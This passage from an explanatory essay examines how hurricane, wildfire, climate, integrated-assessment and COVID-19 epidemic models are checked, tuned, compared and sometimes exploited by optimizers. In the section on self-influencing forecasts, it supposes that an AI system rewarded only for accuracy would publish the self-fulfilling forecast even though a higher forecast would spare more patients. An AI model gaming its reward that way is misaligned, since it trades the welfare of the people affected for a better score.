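Actual hurricanes give a rougher comparison. After Ian hit Florida in September 2022, Verisk estimated insured losses of $42 to $57 billion, Karen Clark & Company about $63 billion, and Moody's RMS $53 to $74 billion. The reinsurer Swiss Re later put the cost at $50 to $65 billion. The three modeling firms' estimates were on the right scale, but the highest figure, $74 billion, was 76 per cent above the lowest, $42 billion. The estimates included businesses as well as homes, and some of the spread came from uncertainty about the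 storm itself.

Builders report much closer agreement for older storms. Moody's RMS (2023) says that its model, released that year, estimates industry losses to within 10 per cent for the hurricanes of 2016 to 2020. Its engineers already knew those losses, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an equally accurate forecast would be.

### Choice, similarity and rare storms

Six builders had models accepted under the 2023 standards, and an insurer can choose among these models. An insurer that always filed the highest estimate would bias its prices upward. If the six models were unbiased and had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15 per cent, the highest estimate would be about 19 per cent too high on average. The regulator can challenge such a filing with the public model, and averaging several models would reduce independent errors, but neither remedy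 removes an error that all the models share.

The optimizer's curse can also hurt an insurer that tries to be accurate. If it uses one model to decide which houses to cover and at what price, it will offer the best deals on houses whose risk the model understates. Those owners are most likely to accept, so the insurer's portfolio will be riskier than the model predicts. A test on all houses in the state could miss this, because the error is concentrated in the houses the insurer covers. If the insurer fails after a storm, the state's guaranty fund pays claims and recovers the money from other insurers, which pass the cost on to their customers.

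Shared standards may also push builders towards similar models. Every builder uses the same short record of hurricanes and must match some of the same insurance claims. In October 2005, RMS, now part of Moody's, asked a panel of scientists how many hurricanes to expect over the next five years. Its revised model, released in 2006, raised estimated losses for Florida and neighbouring coasts by about 40 per cent. The commission accepted only a version based on the long-term record. No hurricane struck Florida again until 2016, which seemed to support the commission's caution, though a lull that long could be luck. But the commission later accepted climate adjustments, which suggests that the standards leave room for new methods.

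In 2017, Jessica Weinkle and Roger Pielke Jr. objected more broadly that science can't settle the true level of hurricane risk, so model builders have to choose among conflicting theories, and those choices have political consequences. The commission can reply that homeowners need a price for insurance anyway, and that it's better to examine the builders' choices than to leave them hidden. That reply justifies having a review, but it doesn't show that the accepted figure is correct.

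The shortage of data is the hardest problem to fix. For the house in the example, the chance of a century without the extreme storm is 82 per cent if it comes once in 500 years and 67 per cent if it comes once in 250, so a hundred years of records at that address would hardly help anyone judge which rate is right. Model builders pool data from the whole coast, but a few storms can still change the results substantially. When Karen Clark & Company added three hurricanes to its record, the resulting changes to its storm simulation shifted estimated average losses by up to 30 per cent in several counties.

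Builders can test parts of a model more thoroughly than the whole, because a single hurricane supplies wind measurements from many weather stations and thousands of damage claims. The commission also requires the wind, damage and insurance parts each to be sound on its own. Otherwise, a model that overstated wind and understated damage could match past losses and then fail badly in a different kind of storm.

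But a builder could validate a model on many weak hurricanes and learn little about the input that matters most in a catastrophe. In a demonstration by the professional team, uncertainty about the distance from a storm's centre to its strongest winds accounted for 17 per cent of the variance in losses from a category 1 hurricane and 89 per cent for a category 5, the strongest class.

### California's review of wildfire models

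Until 2025, California made insurers base the wildfire part of their prices on at least 20 years of past losses. New rules let them use models that the state's Department of Insurance has reviewed, and that year the department completed reviews of models from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company. The department both reviews models and approves insurers' prices, while Florida gives these jobs to separate bodies. California also lets outside parties take part in the review and see confidential material if they agree to keep it secret, whereas Florida's closed meetings admit only the commission, its staff and experts, and the model's builder.

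In return, California also requires a large insurer that uses a model to commit to covering more homes in areas at high risk of fire, with a target of 85 per cent of its statewide market share. This limits the insurer's freedom to use the model to avoid risky houses. The state has also begun work with university researchers on a public wildfire model, which could give its regulator a second opinion like Florida's.

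Wildfire is harder to model than hurricane wind because losses depend on where people and power lines start fires, how firefighters respond and whether flames spread from house to house. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 were an early test of the models. Moody's estimated insured losses of $20 to $30 billion, Karen Clark & Company about $28 billion and Verisk $28 to $35 billion. Swiss Re later put the losses at about $40 billion, more than any of the three had estimated.

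## Climate models and the scenarios optimized on them

Florida's reviewers can test a hurricane model against insurance claims from the next storm, but nobody can check a climate projection for 2100 until it is too late to act on it. Climate scientists therefore rely on indirect tests and comparisons between models. Governments read the projections alongside results from a second kind of model, which searches for the cheapest way to limit warming. The plans it finds have often relied on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide (CO₂) from the air late in the century.

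### Building and comparing climate models

Public institutions, such as Britain's Met Office and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), build most climate models. A model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells, often about 100 km wide, and simulates time in steps of a few minutes to an hour. At each step it uses the physics of motion, heat and radiation to calculate how air, water and energy pass between cells. Most clouds are too small for this grid, so modellers estimate their combined effect with simplified formulas called parameterizations. The user supplies data on greenhouse gases and other outside influences, and the model produces decades of simulated weather.

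The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) asks climate modelling centres around the world to run the same experiments and publish the output. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), who help run the project, write in *Guest post* that they expect more than 30 centres to contribute to the seventh round. Each centre simulates the pre-industrial climate, the climate since 1850, and the climate's response to a 1 per cent annual rise in CO₂ and to a sudden quadrupling of it. Each centre also runs its atmosphere model alone, using measured ocean temperatures.

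CMIP has much less power than Florida's commission. Its mandatory checks cover a model's documentation and file format, and it recruits the documentation's reviewers from the centres that submit models. But publication lets outsiders find mistakes. In February 2026, CMIP (2026) told the centres that someone had noticed a jump between two of the ozone files it supplies as a common input. The corrected historical data had about 10 per cent more ozone, and CMIP asked centres to repeat their runs if they could. In April it replaced the emissions files for two future scenarios because the old ones set all emissions from burning vegetation to zero. Comparing models might not have exposed either error, since the centres were using the same files.

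### Tuning to the observed climate

A climate model can be tested against measurements from recent decades, but modellers have usually already used those measurements to tune uncertain constants, such as how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. A report from the computing centre DKRZ gives the order of work for one German model as freezing the code, applying the final tuning, and then starting the long pre-industrial run.

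Two models can match the same record for different reasons. Greenhouse gases heat the planet, while aerosols, which are fine particles from sources such as coal smoke, mostly cool it by an amount that scientists know only roughly. Suppose the modellers of A assume weak aerosol cooling and those of B assume strong cooling, with heating and cooling in watts per square metre (W/m²):

| | Model A | Model B |
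|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse heating today | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Aerosol cooling today | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Warming per W/m² of net heating | 0.45 °C | 0.63 °C |
| Warming today | 1.26 °C | 1.26 °C |
| Warming once heating is 5.0 and cooling 0.3 | 2.1 °C | 3.0 °C |

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts the average observed warming for 2016 to 2025 at 1.26 °C, and both models reproduce that figure. However, their projections differ by almost a degree for a future with more greenhouse gas and cleaner air.

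As countries clean up their air, it becomes easier to tell from observations which model is closer to the real climate. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps in an idealized test that treats one complex model as the real world. Extending that model's temperature record from 2014 to 2025 roughly halved the variance of the estimate of warming by 2050. Constraining projections with observations in this way works best for the global average, and there is still no consensus on how to apply it to rainfall or extremes. Watson-Parris and colleagues warn that one decade is too short to rank models reliably, so they use it to reject models that clearly conflict with the record.

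Tuning may soon become much easier. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, reports that researchers used AI agents to translate a complete ocean model into a programming framework that can calculate how each constant affects the output. An optimizer could then adjust many constants at once, but it could also find more combinations that, like A or B, fit the past for the wrong reasons.

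### Past climates and old forecasts

Ice cores, sediments and fossils record climates very different from today's. The three periods in ClimateBench are the last warm spell between ice ages (127,000 years ago), the coldest part of the last ice age (21,000 years ago) and the middle of the present warm period (6,000 years ago). The evidence from these periods is indirect and patchy, but it can reveal errors that tuning has hidden, because most tuning uses modern measurements. It is particularly useful for testing climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after CO₂ doubles. Some evidence suggests that models with a sensitivity above 5 °C or below 2 °C simulate past climates that conflict with these records.

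Old projections provide a cleaner test, because their builders couldn't tune them to measurements that didn't exist yet. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later observations. Ten matched the observed rise in global temperature. Fourteen matched when the researchers compared warming per unit of heating, which separates errors about the climate from errors about future emissions. The best-known projection, which James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988, overestimated warming by about 50%, largely because it assumed too much methane and refrigerant gas.

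One of the four evaluators, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute where Hansen made that projection, so the audit wasn't fully independent. But the old projections and the temperature records are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison. The result is strong evidence that models can predict average global temperature, but it doesn't establish that they can predict rainfall in a particular region. Few of the models it covers are still in use.

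### Agreement between related models

Climate modelling centres borrow code from one another, so agreement among thirty models does not mean that thirty teams reached the same answer independently. According to DKRZ, the German model AWI-ESM3 shares its code base with the European model EC-Earth, apart from the ocean component. In 2023, Peter Kuma, Frida Bender and Aiden Jönsson traced the ancestry of 167 atmospheric and climate models and sorted them into 12 main families. Models in the same family often had similar climate sensitivities.

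If every pair of models has errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging $n$ of them reduces the error only as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models would. For 30 models with a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.1 independent models. Adding another 30 raises it only to 3.2. Even teams that share no code can share a mistake, if they learned the same theory of clouds or used the same faulty ozone file.

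### The hot models of the sixth round

In the sixth round of CMIP, about a fifth of the models warmed by 5 °C or more when CO₂ doubled, according to Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, put the very likely range for this warming at 2 to 5 °C. More detailed treatment of ice, water and clouds seems to have increased the warming in some models, according to BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* Making one part of a model more realistic can make the whole model less accurate if the change removes an error that had been cancelling another one.

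Earlier IPCC reports mostly counted each model equally, a practice known as model democracy. For its 2021 report, the panel combined the simulations with evidence from observed warming, past climates and the physics of individual processes. The resulting "assessed warming" gave the hot models less influence.

Researchers who study the effects of warming often kept using the raw models. Climate Foresight describes one study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species after 18 °C of warming by 2300, an outcome experts consider extremely unlikely. Lange (2022), in *Too Hot To Be True*, showed colleagues how hotter models make damage appear earlier in their simulations. A comment in *Nature*, *Climate simulations* (2022), urged the rest of the field to follow the IPCC and weight models by evidence. BloombergQuint reports that the researchers who wrote it worried that nobody was responsible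 for making sure this happened.

Weighting also has problems. A model's rank depends on whether it is judged on temperature, rain or sea ice, and Watson-Parris and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to weight models for every use. Evidence used to set the weights also can't serve as an independent test of the weighted result. A simpler solution for many studies is to ask what happens at 2 °C of global warming instead of in 2060. A hot model reaches 2 °C too early, but its pattern of rain at 2 °C may still be useful.

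### Where the seventh round stands

In June 2026, CMIP's data portal was ready for results from the seventh round. By November, researchers were discussing the first submissions, including some from a Met Office model, at a seminar described in EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026). The research programme CLIVAR will hold a three-day workshop in January 2027 to test the available models against observed trends, before a March deadline for the next IPCC report. It is too early to know whether the new models simulate too much warming.

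Models in this round can calculate the CO₂ in the air from emissions, so their projections will reflect uncertainty about how much forests and oceans absorb. CMIP has also built a public tool that compares model output with observations soon after a centre publishes the output. But the new historical runs extend to 2021, while the old ones stopped in 2014, so developers of the new models have already seen observations from much of the decade that provides a good test of the old ones.

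Open data can also be incomplete. ClimateBench sets entry tests for climate models, such as whether they conserve energy and whether aerosols cool the planet by a plausible amount. When Watson-Parris and colleagues applied the tests to 60 models from the sixth round, only seven had published all the data required, mainly because many centres hadn't run the optional experiments.

### Searching for the cheapest path

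A climate model doesn't choose emissions. That is the work of integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system, land use and a simplified climate. In the version most relevant to planners, an optimizer looks for the cheapest way to stay within a carbon budget $B$:

$$\min \sum_t \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_t E_t\le B.$$

Here $C_t$ is the cost in year $t$, $E_t$ is emissions minus removals in that year, and $r$ is the discount rate, which makes later costs count for less. Other models work through the century in steps and adjust a carbon price until they meet the target.

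Because removals count as negative emissions, a plan can exceed the carbon budget for decades and remove the excess later. The most common method in these models has been to grow plants, burn them for energy, and bury the CO₂ from the chimney. Another option is to use machines that capture CO₂ directly from the air.

Suppose a planner can either avoid emitting a tonne of CO₂ by closing a coal plant early, in 2030, at a cost of $40 per tonne, or emit it and pay for its removal by machine in 2080. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, each dollar spent in 2080 counts for $1/1.05^{50}$, or about 9 cents, in 2030.

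| Assumed cost of removal in 2080 | Discount rate | Cost as counted in 2030 | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 | 5% | $39 | Remove it in 2080 |
| $470 | 5% | $41 | Close the plant in 2030 |
| $450 | 2% | $167 | Close the plant in 2030 |

A $20 change in a price fifty years ahead, or about 4 per cent, reverses the decision, and no engineer can predict the price of an immature technology that accurately. If governments follow the first row for ten billion tonnes and removal ends up costing $900 a tonne, people in 2080 must find $9 trillion or live with the extra CO₂. Their grandparents could have avoided the problem for $400 billion. Full-scale models switch more gradually, because they limit how fast an industry can grow and make each extra tonne more expensive. They also compare dozens of technologies, so the optimizer's curse biases them towards technologies whose costs the modellers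 have underestimated.

### Was the optimizer exploiting an assumption?

Critics argued that this had already happened. Kevin Anderson, a climate scientist at the University of Manchester, examined 400 scenarios from the IPCC's database that gave at least an even chance of staying below 2 °C. In 2015 he reported that 344 of them assumed large-scale use of carbon removal, a technology that hardly existed outside small projects. The following year he and Glen Peters wrote in *Science* that relying on it was a gamble, since later generations would be stuck with the warming if it failed.

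It isn't yet clear whether this was model exploitation in the strict sense, because nobody knows what carbon removal will cost in 2080. But the optimizer favoured an option with very little evidence behind it, and the models usually didn't penalize that. Part of the effect came from the goal rather than the model. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues found in 2019 that lowering the discount rate from 5 to 2 per cent more than halved the overshoot of the carbon budget and cut net removals over the century by about 300 billion tonnes. The choice of discount rate is partly ethical, so better engineering data wouldn't settle it.

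Modellers reply that their scenarios describe what meeting a target would take if certain technologies become available, and that governments chose the targets and delayed emissions cuts. In 2018, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues showed that changes in diet, faster electrification and lower energy use could greatly reduce the need for carbon removal, although most of their pathways still used some. In 2019, Joeri Rogelj and colleagues proposed capping peak warming, which changes the planner's goal but not its cost estimates. The cap rules out scenarios that exceed it mid-century and rely on removals to compensate before 2100.

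The reply is fair to the modellers, but it does less to protect users. A minister who sees large carbon removals in hundreds of scenarios may conclude that the technology is dependable, when many of the models just share an assumption about it.

The seven scenarios for the new climate model runs still use a lot of carbon removal. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) adds up the removals through 2150. The scenario with the lowest warming needs 655 billion tonnes, although its designers tried to keep removals small. Another, which overshoots 1.5 °C by more and then reverses course, needs 2,360 billion tonnes, or about sixty years of today's emissions. It would put about 1,750 billion tonnes underground, more than the 1,460 billion that a 2025 study judged a prudent limit for storage. The study's range for that limit is 1,290 to 2,710 billion, so the scenario may be physically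 possible. The comparison is still a useful audit because it tests the plan against a storage limit that its optimizer didn't have to meet.

Each of the seven scenarios comes from a different integrated assessment model, so two scenarios can differ because of differences between the models as well as the policies the scenarios assume.

### How the IPCC vetted scenarios

For its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC collected and screened more than 2,000 global scenarios from modelling teams. A scenario's 2019 CO₂ emissions from energy and industry had to be within 20 per cent of the real figure, and similar tests applied to methane, nuclear power, and wind and solar power. The IPCC also rejected any scenario with net-negative emissions before 2030, or with more than two billion tonnes of carbon capture from energy in that year. 1,686 scenarios passed, and 1,202 of these had enough detail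 for the IPCC to estimate their warming.

These checks caught scenarios with the wrong starting values. None of the checks capped removals later in the century, when the models relied on removals most. The report discussed the feasibility of large removals separately, but a scenario that looked doubtful on those grounds could stay in the database. Modellers also had a large role in reviewing each other's work, since few other people understand the models well enough.

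Teams are now submitting scenarios for the next report. The *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*, from the modellers' own association, IAMC, set 29 September 2026 as the submission deadline for the first draft. It especially encouraged work on temperature overshoot and on fairness between countries.

### Learned emulators of weather and climate

Technology companies have become important builders too. Google's WeatherNext 3 and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AIFS are learned models that, according to Gavin Schmidt, match conventional weather forecasts and beat them on some short-term measures. Learned climate models also need much less computing power to train than they used to. The atmosphere model in *FASST* (2026) trains in seven hours on a single chip. Once trained, such models are fast enough for a planner to try thousands of options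 on them.

A common score for a set of forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score. It is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. Lower scores are better. If two forecasts are 10 °C and 20 °C and the temperature reaches 15 °C, the score is $5-5=0$. If both forecasts are 10 °C, it is $5-0=5$. The score therefore penalizes a model whose forecasts are wrong and too close together.

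*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight learned models from six groups in a CMIP-style exercise. The models trained on data for 1979 to 2014 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a physics-based forecasting model, so the benchmark is partly model output. They then had to simulate the atmosphere up to 2024 from observed ocean temperatures.

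The organizers kept CO₂ out of the training data because it rises steadily, so a network can use it to infer the date and memorize when each El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, took place. Without CO₂, one model failed to follow the warming trend that a similar earlier version had captured, which suggests that the earlier version had relied partly on the trend's correlation with CO₂.

Most of the learned models had smaller average errors against ERA5 than a conventional NOAA model, although NOAA hadn't tuned its model to ERA5. Henn and colleagues then raised all ocean temperatures by 2 °C and 4 °C, conditions that weren't in the learned models' training data.

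| Learned model | Builder | Response to the warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Google Research | Close to the NOAA model, with extra warming on land |
| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | Close to the NOAA model, with extra warming on land |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Arches Weather | Warming, but no extra on land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Allen Institute for AI | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling on land |
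| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling on land |
| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling on land |

Cooling on land is implausible when every ocean has warmed. Some of the groups designed their models for forecasts close to today's climate, so the failure doesn't necessarily make the models unsuitable for that use. It would matter a great deal to a planner looking for ways to change the climate. Henn and several co-authors had built models in the comparison and published the bad results for their own models.

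Weather emulators have similar trouble with extremes. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained Nvidia's FourCastNet after removing all hurricanes and typhoons of category 3 or above from its training data. Its accuracy for global weather barely changed, but it couldn't forecast category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some strong storms there, so it had learned from storms in other basins. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested several leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The European centre's physics-based model beat them at nearly all forecast ranges, and the AI models' errors grew as events broke records by wider margins.

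Builders can respond by training emulators on more unusual conditions. Gavin Schmidt describes early results from running physics-based models with almost random ocean temperatures, so that an emulator has to learn how the ocean affects the air instead of predicting that conditions will stay much the same. ClimateBench tests learned models without waiting until 2100 to check their predictions. The builder trains the emulator on a physics-based model's simulated past, and the tester compares the emulator's predictions with that model's simulated future.

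## Epidemic models in the COVID-19 pandemic and after

Epidemic modellers can compare a forecast with reality within weeks, far sooner than climate modellers can, but epidemic projections may change what happens. If a government closes schools because a model projects half a million deaths, nobody will observe the epidemic that the model described. The best-known example is from CovidSim, the simulator that Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London used in March 2020 to compare ways of slowing COVID-19.

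### Simulating a country person by person

CovidSim is an individual-based model, which follows every simulated person separately instead of only counting how many are ill. The team had built it years earlier to plan for pandemic influenza. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, describe how the adapted version works:

1. The program fills a map of Britain with simulated people and assigns them to households, schools and workplaces, using census and commuting data.
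2. It introduces infections from early January 2020, doubling every five days. The team set their number so that simulated deaths matched real deaths up to 14 March.
3. Infectious people pass the virus on at home, at school or work, and in the wider community. About a third of infections happen in each setting.
4. Each infected person recovers, goes to hospital or dies, with probabilities that depend on age.
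5. A measure changes the rates of contact. Closing schools removes most contacts there, but raises contacts at home by 50 per cent for the families affected and contacts in the community by 25 per cent.

The most important input is $R_0$, the number of people an average case infects when nobody is immune. The team assumed 2.4, based on the early epidemic in Wuhan, and tested values from 2.0 to 2.6. It also had to guess how people would behave. For example, it assumed that half of households would comply with a voluntary quarantine.

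With an $R_0$ of 2.4, the report gave these projections for Great Britain, which had about 5,000 critical-care beds even after emergency expansion:

| Scenario | Deaths | Critical-care beds needed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Three months of case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
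| Isolation, quarantine and general distancing over two years | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
| The same, plus closing schools and universities | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

In the last two scenarios, the government turns distancing and school closures on when weekly critical-care cases pass a threshold and off when they fall to a quarter of that threshold. The ranges come from different thresholds.

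An outsider could have checked the first figure without the simulator. In the simplest epidemic model, the share of people who eventually catch the virus, $z$, satisfies

$$z=1-e^{-R_0z}.$$

For an $R_0$ of 2.4, $z$, the share of people infected, is 88 per cent. If 0.9 per cent of those infected die, as the team assumed, a population of 65 million would suffer about 515,000 deaths. CovidSim projected that 81 per cent would be infected, with almost the same number of deaths. The simulator was needed mainly to compare the measures, and the guesses about behaviour matter most in that comparison.

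### From the simulator to the lockdown

The model had reached British officials before the report came out. Imperial College London's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), dated 2 March, estimated how much different combinations of measures would reduce deaths and hospital demand. A government advisory group on modelling also compared CovidSim's results with those of other universities' models from the start.

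In mid-March, new hospital data from Italy and Britain doubled the estimate of how many patients would need critical care. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that slowing the epidemic would no longer be enough and that Britain had to suppress it. On 16 March, the day they published the report, Boris Johnson asked the public to avoid non-essential contact, and a week later he ordered a lockdown. The hospital data and the other models supported the same conclusion, so it is hard to say how much CovidSim changed the decision by itself.

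### What the code review, the rerun and the uncertainty study tested

Imperial did not release the code with the report. When it published a cleaned-up version that spring, software engineers objected to its poor structure and to runs that gave different results from the same starting settings. In *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, Chawla (2020) quotes one critic who called the code "horrible" but added that this was to be expected from scientists who aren't trained as software developers. The game programmer John Carmack, who helped clean up the code, found bugs mostly in parts that the simulations did not use. These reviews tested the quality of the software, which does not determine whether the value of $R_0$ or the model's results were right.

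The second check tested whether someone else could reproduce the report's numbers. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the simulations for CODECHECK, a scheme he co-founded to test the code behind scientific papers. CODECHECK (2020) issued its certificate on 29 May. Most of his figures were within 5 per cent of the originals. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* attributes the differences to slightly different population files, averaging over ten runs instead of one, and changes that made the code repeatable. Eglen tested the rewritten program, but the University of Cambridge notes that he did not review the epidemiology, so his check was verification and did not assess whether the projections were realistic.

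In a study published in February 2021, Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and colleagues tested how much CovidSim's results would change if its uncertain input parameters took other plausible values. They counted 940 parameters, ran exploratory tests on 60, and then varied 19 at once in 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. For the first scenario, which combined all four kinds of measure, *Report 9* had projected 8,700 deaths. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and a few possible outcomes were five to six times as high.

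The inputs had an average standard deviation of about 20 per cent of their means. The standard deviation of projected deaths in the first scenario was 61 per cent of the mean, so the simulator roughly tripled the relative uncertainty. Three parameters caused about half of the variation in deaths: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effect of distancing on contacts, and the delay before patients isolate. The last two depend on how people behave, and no laboratory could have measured them in March 2020.

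Edeling and colleagues also compared both scenarios with Britain's recorded deaths, and neither scenario's range fitted them well. The simulated epidemic started too slowly. But the scenarios did not reproduce the measures Britain had taken, so the mismatch can't by itself show that the simulator was wrong. The researchers also took the simulator's structure as given and used the Imperial team's advice to choose the parameters. If the simulator had left out an important route of infection, varying its existing inputs would not have revealed it.

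All three checks came after the lockdown had begun, so ministers had to decide without them. The checks could still correct the model's reputation and improve later versions.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that neither the government nor the public would react, which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely in the report itself, so comparing it with the much lower real number is a poor test of CovidSim. A fairer test is to run the model with the measures Britain took and compare the result with the real epidemic. Researchers at Edinburgh did roughly this in *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, and found that the model would have forecast the later data well if Ferguson's team had assumed a higher $R_0$.

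That is encouraging for the simulator's structure, but the Edinburgh team already knew how the epidemic had gone. As in climate modelling, two versions of a model can fit the same record and still make different predictions, for instance if one combines a more infectious virus with more cautious people. Nobody could rerun Britain's first wave with different measures to see which version was right.

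Publishing a forecast makes the problem worse. Suppose a region would have 1,000 hospital admissions next month if nobody changed their behaviour, and every 100 admissions in a published forecast make people careful enough to prevent 40. If the forecast is $f$, the outcome is

$$1{,}000-0.4f.$$

A forecast of 1,000 admissions leads to 600 and looks badly wrong. Only a forecast of 714 comes true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. An AI system rewarded only for accuracy would learn to publish 714, even though a forecast of 1,000 keeps 114 more people out of hospital.

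### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded

Britain's public inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, reported on the government's decisions in November 2025 and judged them "too little, too late". According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the four governments of the United Kingdom had done and failed to do. The Inquiry praised the speed and quality of the scientific advice, but found that ministers had limited its usefulness by not stating clear objectives. Without an objective, modellers can compare measures but can't say which is best. The Inquiry also recommended recruiting scientific advisers more openly, which could bring in people willing to challenge a model's assumptions.

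The Inquiry relied on modelling for its best-known number. It concluded that delaying the first lockdown led to about 23,000 avoidable deaths by 1 July 2020, as Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025) reports. The figure matches a 2021 estimate by Edward Knock and colleagues, most of them at Imperial. Their model estimated 48,600 first-wave deaths in England, and 25,600 if the lockdown had started a week earlier. The 95 per cent range for the second figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so the number of avoidable deaths could plausibly have been from about 10,000 to 33,000.

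*Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2025), by two longstanding critics of the lockdowns, argues that the Inquiry accepted faulty premises and didn't ask why the government's advisers had left their own assumptions unchallenged. The second criticism matters even if the lockdown was right. Other modellers under the same time pressure did much of the checking in March 2020, and no body like Florida's commission on hurricane models had the job of examining a model before ministers used it.

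### Searching for the best measures

Once a simulator exists, a planner can search it for the best time to close schools or the best order in which to vaccinate people. *Report 9* did a simple version by comparing fixed combinations. For measures that last three months, the results look strange:

| Measures in force for three months | Reduction in total deaths |
|---|---|
| Case isolation and household quarantine | 31% |
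| The same, plus distancing for everyone | 13–19% |
| The same, plus distancing only for over-70s | 49–50% |
| The same, plus distancing for over-70s and school closures | 29–32% |

Adding distancing for everyone increases total deaths, because the stricter measures leave more people without immunity when the simulated government lifts them, and it then does nothing about the second wave. A planner that minimized deaths in this table would keep schools open and let most young people mix. When the same simulator runs for two years and allows measures to return, the strictest combination saves the most lives. The ranking changes because of an assumption about what the government will do in month four. JPMorgan exploited a similar cut-off in California's scheduling software with its midnight bids.

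The best plan can also depend on a single property of the disease or the vaccine. In 2021, Laura Matrajt and colleagues used an epidemic model and an optimizer to work out who should get scarce COVID-19 vaccines first to minimize deaths. With a weak vaccine, the optimizer prioritized older people. With a more effective vaccine and enough doses for much of the population, it prioritized younger people, who spread the virus more. A health service that misjudged the vaccine's effectiveness could therefore have vaccinated the wrong group first.

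In 2021, Dylan Morris and colleagues worked out how best to use a time-limited intervention in a standard epidemic model. Small errors in timing made the epidemic's peak much higher, and simpler plans that performed nearly as well had the same weakness. The researchers recommended acting early and strongly instead of trying to time the intervention perfectly.

Suppose a planner times a closure using hospital figures that reflect infections from two weeks ago. If infections double every five days, as CovidSim initially assumed, there are now seven times as many as the figures reflect. If they double every three days, which later studies found was closer to the truth in Britain in March 2020, there are 25 times as many. A closure timed on the five-day assumption would then begin with more than three times the expected infections.

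AI methods can search far more complicated policies. Pieter Libin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, to schedule school closures during simulated influenza epidemics. Their model covered 379 British districts, and in the largest experiment the system learned a joint policy for 11 of them. They tested the policies only in the simulator, so nobody knows whether they would work in Britain.

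Planners can reduce this dependence by reacting to observations. *Report 9* simulates a government that turns measures on and off when observed critical-care cases cross set thresholds, so the government responds sooner if the virus spreads faster than expected. With the lowest threshold and all four measures, raising $R_0$ from 2.0 to 2.6 increased deaths from 5,600 to 12,000, but the peak stayed well within hospital capacity.

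Another approach is to look for a decision that works well across many versions of the model. Before Cornell University reopened in autumn 2020, its modellers didn't know how quickly the virus would spread among students. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes how they simulated 2,000 combinations of plausible values for the uncertain inputs and compared teaching on campus with teaching online. This let them test whether one option was usually safer, even though they couldn't accurately predict the number of infections. Cornell reopened with regular testing of students, which could also reveal whether the model was wrong.

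### Forecasts registered in advance

Short-term forecasts are easier to audit than scenarios. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week, research groups submitted forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths in a common format, before anyone knew the outcome. The hub didn't inspect their code or restrict their methods. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Climate modelling centres also run common experiments, but they can rarely test their predictions this often.

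The groups submitted ranges as well as single figures. If $l$ and $u$ are the ends of a range that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, its score is

$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,0),$$

and lower is better. Suppose a group gives a 90 per cent range of 80 to 120 admissions and 130 people arrive. The score is $40+20\times10=240$. A wider range of 60 to 140 would have scored only 80. The hub's standard measure, the weighted interval score, averages such scores over several ranges together with the error of the middle estimate. A group can't do well by being vague, because width costs points, or by being overconfident.

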